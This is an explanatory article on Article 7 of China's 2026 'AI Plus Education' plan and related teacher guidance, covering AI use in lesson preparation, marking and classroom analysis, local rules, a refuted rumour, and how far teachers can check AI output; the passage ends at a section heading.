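# AI before, during and after class under China's 2026 "AI Plus Education" plan

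## What the plan says about teaching

The "AI Plus Education" action plan (“人工智能+教育”行动计划) is a Chinese government policy for bringing artificial intelligence into the country's schools, vocational colleges and universities by 2030. The Ministry of Education led the five central agencies that issued it in April 2026. The others were the National Development and Reform Commission, the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology, the Ministry of Science and Technology, and the National Data Administration. Most of the plan's sixteen articles are only distantly related to teachers' daily work, such as those on AI courses for pupils, new university majors, computing power and international conferences. Article 7 is about teaching. Its five sentences cover lesson preparation, the lesson itself, homework and the analysis of what happens in classrooms, with the stated aim of reducing teachers'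 workloads and making them more efficient.

Sources give three different dates for the plan, but all refer to the same text. The Chinese text published by the Ministry of Education (教育部, 2026) is dated 2 April. According to the source note in the Chinese Ministry of Education's *"AI + Education" Action Plan* (2026), an English translation from the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University, the ministry generated the document on 8 April and posted it on its website on 10 April. Caixin's *China Unveils National ‘AI+Education’ Plan to Transform Classrooms by 2030* (2026) gives 8 April as the date of issue. The ministry also held a press conference on 10 April, and Xinhua's *China moves to bring AI into classrooms as it accelerates digital push* (2026) appeared that day.

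The agencies set broad goals for 2030, none of which comes with a number. By then, the "deep integration" of AI and education should have "basically taken shape", AI education should reach every stage of schooling and the general public, and teaching, research and school governance should have undergone "systemic transformation". China should also have a stock of AI uses that other schools can copy. The qualifier "basically" (基本), which is common in Chinese planning documents, leaves officials a good deal of room to decide whether they have met the goals.

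In the plan, "AI education" can mean teaching pupils about AI or using AI to teach any subject. Article 1 covers AI as a subject and continues the work of the Chinese Ministry of Education's 2024 *Notice of the Office of the Ministry of Education* on AI courses in primary and secondary schools. Article 7 covers teaching with AI.

### How the plan came about

The plan followed about two years of preparation. In 2024 the ministry started a programme to "empower" education with AI (人工智能赋能教育行动). At the April 2026 press conference, Zhou Dawang, director of the ministry's science, technology and informatization department, presented the plan as the product of earlier trials that had yielded effective experience, according to Chen's report for the state-run news site Huanqiu, *教育部:智能科学与技术一级学科硕博士授权点已近2000个* (陈, 2026).

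Part of that earlier work went into the national platform, the Smart Education of China website (国家智慧教育平台), which opened in March 2022 and combines recorded lessons and courses with official services. In spring 2025 the ministry released a "2.0 intelligent version". Despite its name, the upgrade consisted mostly of new lessons and services. In *国家平台新升级!增加国家奖学金查询、中小学跨省转学等服务*, a report for the state broadcaster CCTV, Li (李, 2025) listed 9,161 new lessons for primary and secondary schools, 15,111 for universities, and twelve new official services, such as looking up a teaching certificate. The AI tools are in a section of the platform called the AI testing ground (试验场). Peking University supplied four of them, according to *网信工作动态* (2025) by the university's informatization office (北京大学网信办).

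Many of these tools are agents built on generative AI. Generative AI is software that produces text, images, sound, video or code on request by continuing patterns it has learned from a very large number of examples, so its output can read fluently and still be wrong. An agent is a generative AI system set up to carry out a task in several steps, such as marking code or building exercises, usually with its own instructions and a set of documents to consult. An engineering professor at Xi'an Jiaotong University built one as a teaching assistant for a course on new energy. According to *工作简报* (2025), from the university's teaching development centre (西安交通大学教师教学发展中心), the professor collected and cleaned specialist texts and stored them in a database that can be searched by meaning. The agent uses this database to answer students' questions, mark their work and test what they know.

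The plan's preamble cites two higher-level documents. The first, *Outline of the Plan for the Construction of China into an "Education Powerhouse"* (2025), by the CCP Central Committee and the State Council, sets the general course of education policy until 2035. In August 2025 the State Council (2025), China's cabinet, published the second and more specific document, its "AI Plus" opinions, which extend AI to nearly every part of the economy and public life. In one short paragraph on education, the State Council calls for AI in "all elements and processes of education and teaching", names "smart learning partners and virtual teachers" as new models, and wants teaching to fit each pupil's aptitude on a large scale. The opinions set national targets for smart devices and agents of a penetration rate above 70% by 2027 and an adoption rate above 90% by 2030, but the education paragraph contains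 no numerical targets.

In 2025 the ministry also selected 23 large AI models built for education and another 14 for particular academic fields, Zhou said at the press conference. By the time of the plan, it was running pilots in seven eastern provinces, twenty cities in central and western China and eighteen universities, in addition to 509 schools that serve as bases for AI education, according to Huanqiu (环球网).

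It is hard to judge how much these trials had proved from the results that officials chose to publicise. Yang Zongkai, who chairs the ministry's advisory committee on digital education, told Huanqiu that at a middle school in Yinchuan, 67% of pupils had markedly improved their listening and speaking with an AI learning companion, and marking had become 50% more efficient. Neither figure comes with a comparison group or an explanation of how it was measured. The ministry seems to regard AI's effect on traditional teaching as an open question, since Zhou also described a long-term survey, on the scale of 100,000 people, meant to establish it.

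### Article 7, sentence by sentence

In the first sentence, the agencies say they want to strengthen the use of "intelligent teaching systems" throughout the process of education, "before, during, and after class", to reduce burdens and raise efficiency (减负增效). They define none of these terms. An intelligent teaching system could be a chatbot that drafts a worksheet or an office machine that scans and marks paper homework. "Burden" might mean hours worked, the number of separate chores, or the strain of doing them. The two aims may also conflict, since a teacher who marks twice as much homework in the same evening is more efficient but no less burdened.

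The second sentence is about the time before class. AI is to help teachers with learning-situation analysis (学情分析), which means working out what a class or a pupil already knows and gets wrong. It is also to generate teaching materials in several media, improve lesson plans and simulate the teaching process. Simulation probably means trying out a lesson on software before teaching it to pupils, though the agencies do not explain. The sentence ends with "lesson preparation through human-computer co-creation", which gives both teacher and system a part in the work without specifying how they divide it.

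The plan's third sentence covers teaching during class. The agencies want schools to explore human-machine collaboration (人机协同), which the CSET translators render as "human-computer coordinated" teaching, and AI systems are to "participate in teaching processes". The Chinese noun here, 教学环节, refers to the segments that make up teaching, so the most natural reading is that a system takes over certain parts of a lesson while a teacher runs the whole. The plan does not mention the State Council's "virtual teachers". The third sentence also covers interactive virtual experiments, immersive experiences and feedback fitted to the individual pupil. Its stated purpose is now better classroom education, and it does not mention workload.

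The fourth sentence covers homework. AI is to assist teachers with homework management ("assignment management" in the English translation), which means setting, collecting, marking and following up homework, and the agencies want to promote "intelligent grading, question answering, and tutoring". *China to include AI in teacher exams and transform education system* (2026), from the English-language state broadcaster CGTN, summarised this last stage of teaching as "post-class evaluation", which is broader than the original. Exams belong to Article 8, on governance, where the agencies promote AI for setting papers, invigilating and marking. Using AI to mark homework therefore falls under a different item of the plan from using it to mark entrance exams, and a wrong mark has different consequences in each case.

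The fifth sentence does not fit the division into before, during and after class. Schools are to use AI to "analyze classroom teaching behavior" and to bring the evidence into teaching research (教研), the long-established practice in Chinese schools by which teachers of a subject study and discuss lessons together. The only purpose Article 7 gives for this is to "help teachers improve teaching quality". CSET's introductory note to the translation is less favorable, listing "improving the effectiveness of classroom surveillance of teachers and students" among the plan's uses of AI. Article 8 partly supports that description, because the agencies want faster analysis of large amounts of monitoring data, but for campus safety. The sentence in Article 7 sets no limits on who may see the analysis, how long a school may keep it or whether a head teacher may use it in an appraisal, so a school could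 cite it to justify either a coaching tool or an inspection tool.

Personalised teaching appears more widely in the plan as a goal than burden reduction does. The word for burden reduction, 减负, occurs only once, in the opening sentence of Article 7. Personalised teaching here means teaching fitted to the individual pupil within ordinary mass schooling. Article 7 refers to it only in connection with individual feedback in class. Article 6, on pupils' learning, adds AI learning companions, digital records for each pupil and learning paths that adjust to "abilities, characteristics, and interests". In Article 12, on future classrooms, the agencies propose building profiles of pupils through data analysis to support "personalized learning in education at scale".

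These two goals can conflict. Thirty different sets of exercises take longer to check than one, unless the teacher trusts the system that made them. The agencies do not discuss this problem or say what teachers should do with any time they save. At the ministry's press conference, Yao Xiaoying, head teacher of a primary school in Shenzhen, said that AI can take over standardised work such as explaining content and marking, and that teachers should spend more of their time on pupils' curiosity, imagination and character. Sun (孙, 2026) reported these remarks in *“人工智能+教育”迎来加速跑*, for the overseas edition of the *People's Daily*.

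### What kind of document it is

The plan is a policy document, not a statute. The five agencies sent it out with a notice asking recipients to carry it out conscientiously, but a teacher who ignores AI breaks no rule in it. The CSET translation can easily give English readers a different impression because it uses "shall" throughout ("Support shall be provided", "models shall be explored"). The Chinese text of Article 7 has no such word. Its sentences string together verbs without a subject, as is usual in Chinese policy writing, and the choice of verb gives some indication of how settled each use of AI is.

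| Stage | Task | Verb in the Chinese text |
|---|---|---|
| Before class | Lesson preparation, automatic generation of materials | 支撑 (support) |
| Before class | Learning-situation analysis | 辅助 (assist) |
| During class | Human-machine collaboration in teaching | 探索 (explore) |
| During class | Virtual simulation experiments | 开发 (develop) |
| After class | Homework management | 辅助 (assist) |
| After class | Marking, answering questions, tutoring | 推进 (promote) |
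| Analysis of teaching | Analysis of classroom behaviour | 利用 (use) |
| Analysis of teaching | New forms of professional development | 构建 (build) |

Officials usually write "explore" when they want local trials and "promote" when a practice is already under way. The wording therefore suggests that the agencies thought AI marking was ready to spread, while AI participation in lessons still needed testing. CGTN left out this distinction when it reported that AI "will be used throughout the teaching process".

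Article 7 contains no quota of schools or lessons, no budget, no accuracy standard for marking systems, and no measure of hours saved for checking the promise to teachers. Other articles fill these gaps only in part. In Article 11 the agencies call for a system to assess what educational AI applications can do, with the best agents going onto the national platform, and in Article 16 they call for safety assessment standards, but neither article sets a threshold. In Article 14 they mention buying services and mixing public with private money, but give no sums. Schools have to look to the teacher guidance of November 2025 and to local rules for what teachers may hand over to AI and what they must still do in person.

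Local officials cannot safely ignore the plan. OODA Loop, a trade publication on technology and security, wrote that the State Council's opinions "function as directive roadmaps" in practice, with compliance expected at every level. The plan ranks below those opinions but follows from them, and its last section is firmer in tone than Article 7. In that section, the agencies tell localities and schools to write "AI + Education" into their development plans and to draw up implementation plans "suited to their own actual circumstances". They also want a standing, data-based mechanism for supervising how AI is applied. Officials who expect supervision have a reason to produce figures, and figures have begun to appear one level down.

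In the north-east, Heilongjiang's education department and seven other departments issued an early provincial plan by late June 2026, which aims to make the use of AI in education routine by 2027, TMTPost (钛媒体) reported in *《黑龙江省推进“人工智能+教育”行动方案》出台*. Gansu, a poorer province in the north-west, relies much more on numerical targets. Yin (尹, 2026) reported in September, in *甘肃发布“人工智能+教育”行动计划*, that the province wants human-machine collaboration in teaching to reach basically all teachers by 2030, and that more than 10,000 young teachers a year are to go through an online "intelligent diagnosis" of their classroom teaching ability with AI. The national agencies wanted schools to explore such collaboration, but Gansu has made it a coverage target. This target measures how many teachers use AI, but not whether their lessons improve or they work less in the evenings, and Yin's report does not define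 how much use would count.

Hunan's plan, from November, has eighteen tasks. Shen (沈, 2026), in *18项任务划重点！未来五年湖南将这样推进“人工智能+教育”*, described a teaching model with three parties, "teacher, student, machine", and teacher training centred on using AI for lesson preparation, tutoring and teaching research. The province also addressed two points that Article 7 does not cover. It will fund the work from existing budgets, let suitable projects qualify for local government bonds and invite private capital. It also wants a review mechanism, involving both people and machines, for AI that helps to set questions, mark papers and assess pupils.

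The central ministry has kept working on the conditions for Article 7. In July 2026 it gathered education officials from 21 pilot provinces in Jinan to push for deeper use of the national platform. *国家智慧教育平台全面深化应用试点推进会召开* (Zheng 郑, 2026) reports that the meeting called for an analysis of weak points and recurring problems, an unusually plain admission for an official meeting, though the report does not name the problems. *教育部：将实施“人工智能+教师发展”行动* (Cheng 程, 2026) reports that in September, five months after the plan, the ministry announced AI literacy training for all teachers. At least in the short run, the training is one more demand on the teacher time that Article 7 is supposed to free.

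## What AI may do and what the teacher must do

The plan's general approach is human-machine collaboration, its term for teachers and AI systems sharing a task. In the preamble, the Chinese Ministry of Education and its partner agencies make such collaboration a mark of "smart education" as a whole, and in Article 12 they call for new teaching models built on it. As in Article 7, they do not specify which parts of the work teachers may hand over to AI. They also do not say who is responsible for a mistake.

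The phrase can describe at least three arrangements. In *assistance*, AI offers material or suggestions and the teacher decides, for example by asking for five ways to introduce fractions and choosing one. In *delegation*, AI does the task and the teacher checks the result, as when software marks worksheets and the teacher reviews the marks before handing them back. In *replacement*, AI output reaches pupils or parents without a teacher deciding or checking anything. The product alone doesn't show which arrangement a school has, because delegation to a marking program becomes replacement whenever the teacher is too tired to check the marks.

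Some Chinese educators set a higher standard for "collaboration". In *AI时代，教师如何做好技术驾驭者* (2026), a report in the national education newspaper China Education News (中国教育报), Yu Shengquan of Beijing Normal University regards AI as an "external cognitive network" that should match the teacher's own knowledge and continuously interact with it, and so strengthen the teacher's thinking. Wang Linhao, a primary school teacher in Henan, makes a similar point in the report, arguing that teachers who cannot judge a generated lesson design cannot claim to have created it with AI. By this standard, a teacher's approval of a design means little unless the teacher knows enough to reject a bad one.

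Before the plan appeared, education officials had begun to distinguish between using AI to assist teaching and using it to replace teaching. In May 2025, one of the Chinese Ministry of Education's advisory committees issued the *Guide to Using Generative Artificial Intelligence in Primary and Secondary Schools* (2025). Under the guide, AI may complement human-led teaching but not replace it, according to *Guideline to regulate use of artificial intelligence in schools* (Zou, 2025). Six months later, a different committee set out, task by task, what this means for teachers.

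### The teacher guidance of November 2025

The ministry's expert committee on the teaching workforce (教育部教师队伍建设专家指导委员会, 2025) wrote the teacher guidance, *教师生成式人工智能应用指引（第一版）*. It was the first national document on generative AI specifically for teachers and applies from kindergarten to university, according to *网传“禁止教师用AI备课”？* (2026), an article by 全国教育辟谣平台, a national platform that refutes rumours about education. The committee names six areas in which teachers may use generative AI and gives five example uses for each.

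| Area | Example uses |
|---|---|
| Learning | Dialogue with AI in a role; educational games; personalised learning; group inquiry; cross-subject projects |
| Teaching | Learning-situation analysis; lesson plans; slides; classroom interaction; homework design |
| Personal development (育人) | Moral, physical, aesthetic, labour and mental health education |
| Evaluation | Classroom evaluation; homework feedback; test questions; marking criteria; diagnosis of learning |
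| Management | Class management; school administration; contact with parents; spotting unusual behaviour; classroom organisation |
| Research | Reflection on lessons; practice in simulated situations; study of a topic; teaching research; research projects |

Six norms follow, each with three examples of conduct. Teachers must keep the leading role in educating pupils, review what AI generates, respect academic honesty, guide pupils' own use of AI, handle data lawfully and keep to legal and socially acceptable content. Most of the eighteen examples combine a duty or a permission with a prohibition, about a third contain no prohibition, and only one, on illegal and harmful content, consists entirely of prohibitions. The rumour-refuting platform is therefore only partly right to present them as a list of what teachers may not do.

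The committee requires teachers to lead values guidance, moral education, emotional development and psychological support, and forbids them to let technology take their place. If a pupil is troubled or faces a hard ethical choice, the teacher may not offer AI-generated text as the final answer. Teachers may use AI to gather cases and news for a moral education activity if they check the material and run the activity themselves. The thirty uses also include an AI-assisted report on a pupil's psychological development, as a reference for counselling and crisis intervention. The committee therefore reserves only the leading role for teachers, and it leaves schools to judge when a teacher who relies on such a report is no longer leading.

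To get a lesson plan, the teacher uploads the topic, the textbook content, information about the class and a preferred teaching method. The system then drafts a plan or improves an existing one, producing what the committee calls "suggestions" (教案建议). The teacher has to check these against the curriculum standards, correct errors, outdated material and faulty logic, and adjust the difficulty, amount and presentation to suit the class. The committee strictly forbids using generated content without review. Highly sensitive or risky material needs more than one reviewer, and anything sensitive about ethnicity, religion or ideology should go to the school's responsible department.

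The rules on marking depend on the kind of work. AI may mark objective questions, such as multiple choice, and structured written answers. For essays and reports, it may give a first reading and help score them against criteria the teacher enters, while the teacher concentrates on the pupil's thinking and creative expression. Teachers may not directly adopt an automatic result as the pupil's final evaluation for a composition, artwork or other open-ended task. The committee did not define "final evaluation", which might include the mark on a weekly composition or only the grade at the end of term. It also did not specify what share of marks teachers should check.

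Pupils' data come under stricter rules. Before using AI to analyse grades or write reports on them, or uploading any document, teachers must remove sensitive details such as names and family information. They must also read the tool's privacy policy to make sure that nobody uses the data for non-educational purposes or shares them with third parties. Recording a lesson requires separate consent, and the committee bans the sale or unlawful supply of pupils' data. Some of the thirty uses are hard to reconcile with these rules. For example, the committee recommends automatic weekly reports to parents on a child's classroom performance and homework, which have to be about one particular child. A teacher can swap the name for a code and restore it afterwards, but this takes time, and a sufficiently detailed record may identify a pupil even without a name.

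The committee set no penalties for teachers. It asked local authorities to write detailed rules and set up a procedure for assessing and approving AI tools, and asked schools to include the guidance in their own regulations. Xiamen's education bureau adopted the list of uses, and much of its wording, as a reference framework for its teachers. Universities have also written their own rules. According to China Daily's *Fudan University sets AI education guidelines* (2026), the Shanghai university lets its lecturers use AI to create teaching scenarios, design problems of graded difficulty and write class exercises, while the lecturers continue to lead the class.

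### How local rules gave rise to a rumour

The education department of Shandong, a province on the east coast, was much blunter in August 2026. Its outline for teaching AI as a subject made teachers responsible for designing their teaching and strictly forbade them to let AI "directly replace" lesson preparation and teaching (直接替代备课授课), according to 经济观察网's *山东规范中小学人工智能通识教育 严禁AI代写作业替代备课授课* (2026), which cites the provincial newspaper Dazhong Daily. The outline also requires at least six AI lessons a year in the first two grades and at least eight in grades three to nine.

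The ban's meaning depends heavily on the word "directly" (直接), which is not defined in 经济观察网's account. The department also restricted AI in teaching to supporting inquiry, prompting thought, improving feedback "and the like" (等). A strict reading leaves little room for AI to generate lesson plans or slides, although the ministry's committee recommends both. On a looser reading, "and the like" could include them. It is also unclear whether the ban applies to other subjects, such as mathematics, because it appears in an outline for AI classes.

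Pei Zhaojiu (裴朝久, 2026), deputy head of an education bureau in Xinjiang, defends the ban in *“善用”而不“滥用”人工智能*, a commentary for 中国教育报, arguing that Shandong is setting a boundary and does not want to limit the technology. Pei's examples of misuse include teachers having AI directly generate their lesson plans, slides and even what they say in class. The commentary also praises AI preparation systems that help teachers assemble material and analyse what pupils know.

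In Wuhan, the education bureau of Jiang'an district sorted uses of AI into three groups: allowed (能用), to be approached with caution (慎用) and forbidden (禁用). Neither the rumour-refuting platform nor 中国教育报 lists the uses in each group. Liu Jia, a professor of education at Yangzhou University, suggested a similar order in *让AI成为教师教学的“好助手”* (2026), a report in the national newspaper Guangming Daily (光明日报). Liu would let teachers experiment freely with AI when preparing lessons and teaching materials, but would have them use it carefully to assess pupils' schoolwork or look for mental health problems. Such a list is easier to follow than Shandong's formula because teachers can look up the task, but it doesn't help them tell delegation from replacement, which depends on what the teacher does after the system has finished.

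By October, social media accounts were claiming that the authorities had banned teachers from preparing lessons with AI and would investigate those who did. 全国教育辟谣平台 traced the claims to new rules in Shandong, Yunnan, Heilongjiang and elsewhere. The accounts had quoted the Shandong ban without mentioning that official policy also encourages teachers to use AI, and had read "replace" as "use". China's internet regulator then included the claim in its monthly list of refuted rumours (中国网信网, *办理社保卡金卡领补贴、禁止教师用AI备课、涉西藏巴青地震传言……别信，都已辟谣*, 2026). A real ban would have affected a very common practice, since 92.3% of the 86,000 teachers surveyed by the ministry's educational technology centre had used AI in their classroom teaching, according to 中国教育报.

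The rumour was false, but the official wording had made it easier to believe. The department had reportedly limited AI to "only" (仅用于) purposes such as inquiry, thought and feedback, whereas the platform's correction said that Shandong "allows" AI for them. Pei's examples of misuse could also have led readers to think that generated lesson plans were forbidden. Ge Liya, who heads the information centre of a district education bureau in Hebei, told 中国教育报 that teachers at a recent training session most often said they did not know whether AI belonged at a certain point in a lesson, or whether using it three times in one lesson was too much.

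### Three hard cases

Suppose a teacher has AI generate a lesson plan, reads it once, finds nothing wrong and teaches it unchanged. Under the platform's standard, AI is a legitimate aid as long as the teacher keeps the main responsibility for the design, so this teacher has done nothing wrong. The teacher guidance is harder to satisfy. One careful reading could count as review, but the committee also tells teachers to adjust the plan to the class. If the plan already suits the class, a change made only to comply would be pointless. Shandong's ban on direct replacement seems aimed at cases much like this one, though the teacher could reply that accepting a plan is also a decision.

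Teachers disagree about how much of the teaching design they may leave to AI. Dou Wentao, who teaches at a Beijing secondary school, told 中国教育报 that AI can search for information and organise data, but that teachers must never outsource teaching design or the judgement of what pupils know. The teacher guidance is broader and includes AI help with both. Jin Wenyang, a physics teacher in Tianjin, told 光明日报 that teachers should first form their own approach and framework, and only then have AI add ideas and improve details. This is probably the most useful of the tests, because a teacher who starts from a finished plan has nothing to compare it with and can only look for obvious mistakes.

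Ready-made material caused problems before AI too. Luo Chen, who teaches Chinese at a township primary school in Guizhou, used to rely on model essays from reference lesson plans, many of which described scenes that village children had never experienced. Luo now uses AI to generate material about local markets and harvest customs, which gives the pupils something to write about. An unchanged AI plan might therefore suit a class better than an unchanged plan by a distant human author. The reason to object to using one is that the teacher has given it too little thought, since we can't judge a plan's quality by its origin alone.

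A teacher who accepts an AI's mark for a composition without checking it breaks the guidance if that mark serves as the final evaluation. The committee allows automatic marking of multiple-choice questions, although its general ban on unreviewed content might still apply, depending on whether a tick or a cross counts as "generated content". Zhang Weichun, deputy head of the schools committee of a national association for educational technology, told 光明日报 that AI should do procedural, repeatable work in which errors are easy to spot, and included the first round of marking as an example. But if a composition that deserved nine points receives seven, only someone who reads the composition can spot the error, so Zhang's rule, applied strictly, would justify giving AI less marking than Zhang suggests.

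The third case is a generated comment that goes to parents under the teacher's name. The committee wants comments on pupils to rest on real observation and care, and warns against templates and empty phrases, but it also recommends automatic reports and performance reviews for parents. Jing'an, a district of Shanghai, tried to reconcile the two in a guide on AI in ideological and political education. Lu (陆, 2026) reports in *AI助力“大思政课”教学静安划定分学段使用边界* that teachers there may generate standard messages to parents but must do the core content themselves. The rule works well for a notice about a school trip, which is entirely standard, but an end-of-term comment is nearly all core content, so the teacher would have to write nearly all of it.

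An AI-written comment can mislead parents even after the teacher has checked it for errors. A parent who reads that a daughter "has become more confident in discussion" will assume that the teacher noticed the change. If the system inferred it from participation data and the teacher merely found it plausible, the parent may overestimate how closely the teacher has been watching, even if the comment is true. The committee requires pupils to declare AI use in their homework and teachers to declare it in academic papers, but it has no such rule for comments to parents.

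### When checking becomes a formality

Chinese officials and many of the teachers they consult rely on the same principle in all these cases, that the teacher reviews what AI produces and remains responsible for it. As Jin put it, AI is a teaching aid and does not make educational decisions. The principle is sound because parents and pupils need a person they can ask for an explanation and a correction, and the teacher knows the class better than any supplier does. Teachers have long been responsible for textbooks and exercises that they chose but did not write. They also have more reason to check AI's output carefully if they can't blame the software for its mistakes.

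The objection is that careful checking is hard to keep up when the output is plentiful and mostly right. If 45 pupils each answer 20 questions and a system marks 98% of the 900 answers correctly, 18 marks are wrong. A teacher who checks 30 marks at random has about a 54% chance of finding no errors. After several evenings like this, the teacher may reasonably conclude that checking is a waste of time. To be sure of finding all 18 errors, the teacher would have to check all 900 marks, which means doing the marking again. The figures are invented, but the difficulty does not depend on them. As a system improves, each check finds fewer errors, and the remaining ones become harder to catch.

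Individual feedback gives teachers more to review. After each test, Jin's system produces a study plan for every pupil, with a list of errors, their likely causes, advice and suggested study time. Teachers review each plan before sending it. 光明日报 does not report how long that takes. At two minutes a plan, a class of 45 would take an hour and a half. At ten seconds a plan, it would take under eight minutes, but the teacher could hardly compare the diagnosis with the pupil's paper. Both would count as reviewing every plan, and the national plan's promise of a lighter workload favours the faster review.

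Once checking is nominal in this way, holding the teacher responsible determines who is blamed for an error but does little to prevent it. It can also be unfair, because a teacher cannot be expected to notice a fault that shows up only across thousands of marks, and the supplier is better placed to find it. The committee asks suppliers to assess safety and register their algorithms, and asks teachers to report faulty content to suppliers, but it does not explain how teachers and suppliers should share the blame.

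The objection is strong against using a signature as proof of control, but weaker against keeping teachers responsible, since nobody else in the school is better placed to notice that a mark or comment does not fit a particular child. Holding teachers responsible requires support that an individual teacher cannot supply. Liu proposes a "white list", under which schools admit only tools that have passed a review of data security and suitability for education. If that review also measured a marking system's error rate on real pupils' work for each type of question, teachers would know which types to check most carefully, which they cannot learn from a sample of thirty marks. The committee wants local authorities to assess tools and monitor their use, but has not set an acceptable error rate.

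What schools reward also influences how carefully teachers check AI output. Liu wants teacher appraisals to count the real effects of individual guidance and emotional care, instead of only how often a teacher uses AI. Gansu's coverage target for human-machine collaboration works against this, because a teacher who approves everything unread counts towards it as much as one who reads every line.

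## Preparing lessons with AI

Teachers can most easily catch AI's mistakes during lesson preparation, because no pupil has seen the material yet. The table below shows the four uses of AI that Article 7 lists for this stage. The Chinese text does not specify what kind of plan (方案) AI should optimise, but the sentence is about lesson preparation, so 方案 almost certainly means the lesson plan.

| Task | What the teacher puts in | What the system produces |
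|---|---|---|
| Learning-situation analysis | Test and homework results without pupils' names | Weak topics, common errors, groups of pupils at similar levels |
| Generation of materials | Syllabus, aims of the lesson, a description of what is wanted | Pictures, video, exercises, interactive pages |
| Improvement of the plan | Draft plan, textbook pages, information about the class | A revised plan or a list of suggestions |
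| Simulation | A plan or teaching task, profiles of imaginary pupils | A practice lesson and a record of what the pupils misunderstood |

### Finding out what the class knows

Learning-situation analysis usually starts with a test. The teacher uploads the results, with each question labelled by topic. The system calculates the score rate for each question, which is the points the class earned divided by the points available, and then combines the rates by topic. It also sorts pupils into levels. Jin Wenyang, the physics teacher in Tianjin, set up such a tool because teachers were going through every test paper from beginning to end, although their pupils had all made different mistakes. 光明日报 reported that the tool's dashboard shows the score rate for each question, the class's grasp of each topic and the spread of pupils across levels.

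A score rate shows where a class went wrong, but the system needs the pupils' actual answers to find out why. Suppose 20 of 45 pupils add 1/2 and 1/3 and get 2/5. The score rate would show only that many pupils got the question wrong, whereas the answers show that these 20 added the numerators and denominators separately. The teacher can then start the next lesson with that mistake.

Before a maths lesson at Beijing No. 13 Secondary School, an AI agent analysed several weeks of participation, homework and quiz results, according to Xinhua's *China's AI classroom revolution takes root* (2026). Within minutes it generated sequences of questions for pupils at different levels, which teachers reviewed and refined. Xinhua does not report how often the teachers thought its analysis was wrong.

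The teacher guidance is more ambitious and calls for reports on pupils' interests and cognitive traits (认知特点) as well as their knowledge. Marks are weak evidence of interests or cognitive traits. They also help little when a class starts a new topic, since past tests can show only whether pupils have mastered what the topic builds on. Liu Jia, the education professor at Yangzhou, told 光明日报 that competent teachers ask whether the data reflect their pupils' real situation. Teachers can often check this with little effort by having three or four pupils explain an answer before building a lesson on the report.

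### Generating materials

Under the teacher guidance, a teacher who wants slides enters the syllabus and the lesson's aims, and AI supplies pictures, videos, exercises and formulas. A language model typically writes the exercises and a description of each picture, and an image model generates the picture from that description. For interactive material, the language model writes the code for a web page, so the teacher does not need to know how to program.

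The AI company iFlytek (科大讯飞) demonstrated AI lesson preparation at a trade fair in Changsha, using "The Charcoal Seller" (卖炭翁), a Tang dynasty poem. A teacher gives an instruction, and the system builds a scene in which pupils "travel" to the old capital, Chang'an, according to *AI来到教学一线，如何帮助教师轻装上阵？* (2026), a report in the overseas edition of the *People's Daily*. This was a sales demonstration and is not evidence that pupils understand the poem better afterwards. The poem's best-known lines are about an old man in thin clothes who hopes for colder weather so that his charcoal will sell. A virtual walk through Chang'an could help pupils picture him or distract them from these lines, and the teacher has to decide which is more likely.

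Exercises are easier to check, because the teacher can compare them with the textbook. One of the teachers in *Standard-Anchored Delegation in Teachers' Use of Generative AI* (2026) generated a twelve-question test and found that only three or four questions matched the book. The rest may have been correct, but they would have prepared a class poorly for an exam on that book. The teacher kept using AI for tests and considered this safe because of the comparison with the textbook. Another participant pointed out that such checks are risky for anyone who does not know the subject, which is a problem for teachers who use AI because they are teaching outside their field.

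### Improving the plan

A lesson-plan generator is often an ordinary language model with some extra steps around it. *TriQuest* (2025) describes a four-step platform for planning lessons that combine several subjects. The program fits the teacher's entries into a template, a language model and then a person improve the resulting prompt, the model writes the plan, and a final module assesses its quality. Other developers rely more on existing lesson plans. *SciEval* (2026) describes LessonPlanLM, whose developers trained a model on more than 100,000 plans, and LANG, which reduces errors by looking up material from a collection of 10,000 good plans as it writes.

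To improve lesson plans, a system must also be able to recognise bad ones. *SciEval* points out that existing collections contain mostly good plans and few of the flawed or borderline ones that developers need to train a system to judge plans. A tool built on such a collection might tidy a plan's wording but leave a useless activity in place.

*LessonPlanner*, a 2024 system, guides novice teachers more closely, taking them through the psychologist Robert Gagné's nine teaching steps. In a trial, twelve users produced better plans with it than with the ordinary ChatGPT interface and found the work easier. The trial was small, but the result suggests that AI helps teachers more when the software guides them through a lesson part by part than when they request a whole plan at once.

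### Three teachers at work

Chinese newspapers have described three teachers whose cases cover most stages of lesson preparation. Mo Weihong teaches morality and law at a primary school in Xiangtan, Hunan. The subject has a uniform textbook, but schools add their own requirements, such as using local legal cases in one lesson or fitting another to the school's moral education theme for the term. The plans Mo got from a general AI system never met these requirements. 光明日报 reports that she therefore "trained" the system before asking it for anything, gradually entering the lesson topics, the school's requirements and her own earlier plans. The system could then produce a full set of materials consisting of a lesson design, a preview sheet and a worksheet.

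"Training" here probably means giving the system documents and examples to consult, which any teacher can do, rather than altering the underlying model. Mo has since taken her laptop to nearby schools to help other teachers set up their own assistants, without meetings or lectures on theory.

In the summer of 2026, Wang Linhao, the primary school teacher in Henan, wanted to apply a new guide on "learning by doing" (做中学) in science education to a Chinese lesson, but he did not yet understand the policy. The lesson was on "Watching the Tide" (观潮), a fourth-grade text about the tidal bore on the Qiantang River. Wang posed as a beginner and had an AI agent explain the policy, then added the requirements for the subject and grade and attached his own material, according to 中国教育报.

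Wang had expected a science experiment, but the agent treated the text as descriptive prose and built the lesson around why the Qiantang tide is a wonder of the world, with a digression on tides and the moon's gravity. He says he had to keep judging what to accept and what to discard. The digression is a good example. The moon's gravity raises tides on many coasts, but the Qiantang has such a spectacular bore largely because the bay narrows like a funnel. A plan that mentions only the moon is accurate but doesn't explain why the Qiantang tide is exceptional.

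Luo Chen, a teacher in Guizhou, used AI to generate pictures of local scenes for a lesson on "The customs of my hometown" (家乡的风俗), telling it to keep to life in the township. One pupil immediately recognised a blessing ceremony in the fields, and another added that the best part was scattering grain to wish for a good harvest. The pupils knew the ceremony well enough to check the pictures themselves, though photographs of the real ceremony might have worked just as well. Luo says that participation and marks have improved since teachers at the school began using AI, but 中国教育报 gives no figures.

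Mo and Luo both got better material by telling the system more about their schools, but such descriptions can also change a lesson in ways the teacher didn't ask for. In *ChatGPT's pedagogical approach and the potential for hidden curriculum*, Rubel and Goidel found that when their prompts for maths plans described a "successful" school, ChatGPT added further mathematical concepts and more advanced technology. For a "struggling" school, it added monitoring, reinforcement and emotional support. Some of that may be good teaching, but a rural teacher who describes a class as weak may get an easier lesson without having asked for one. Giving the system the pupils' specific errors would be safer than using a general label.

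### Trying out a lesson on simulated pupils

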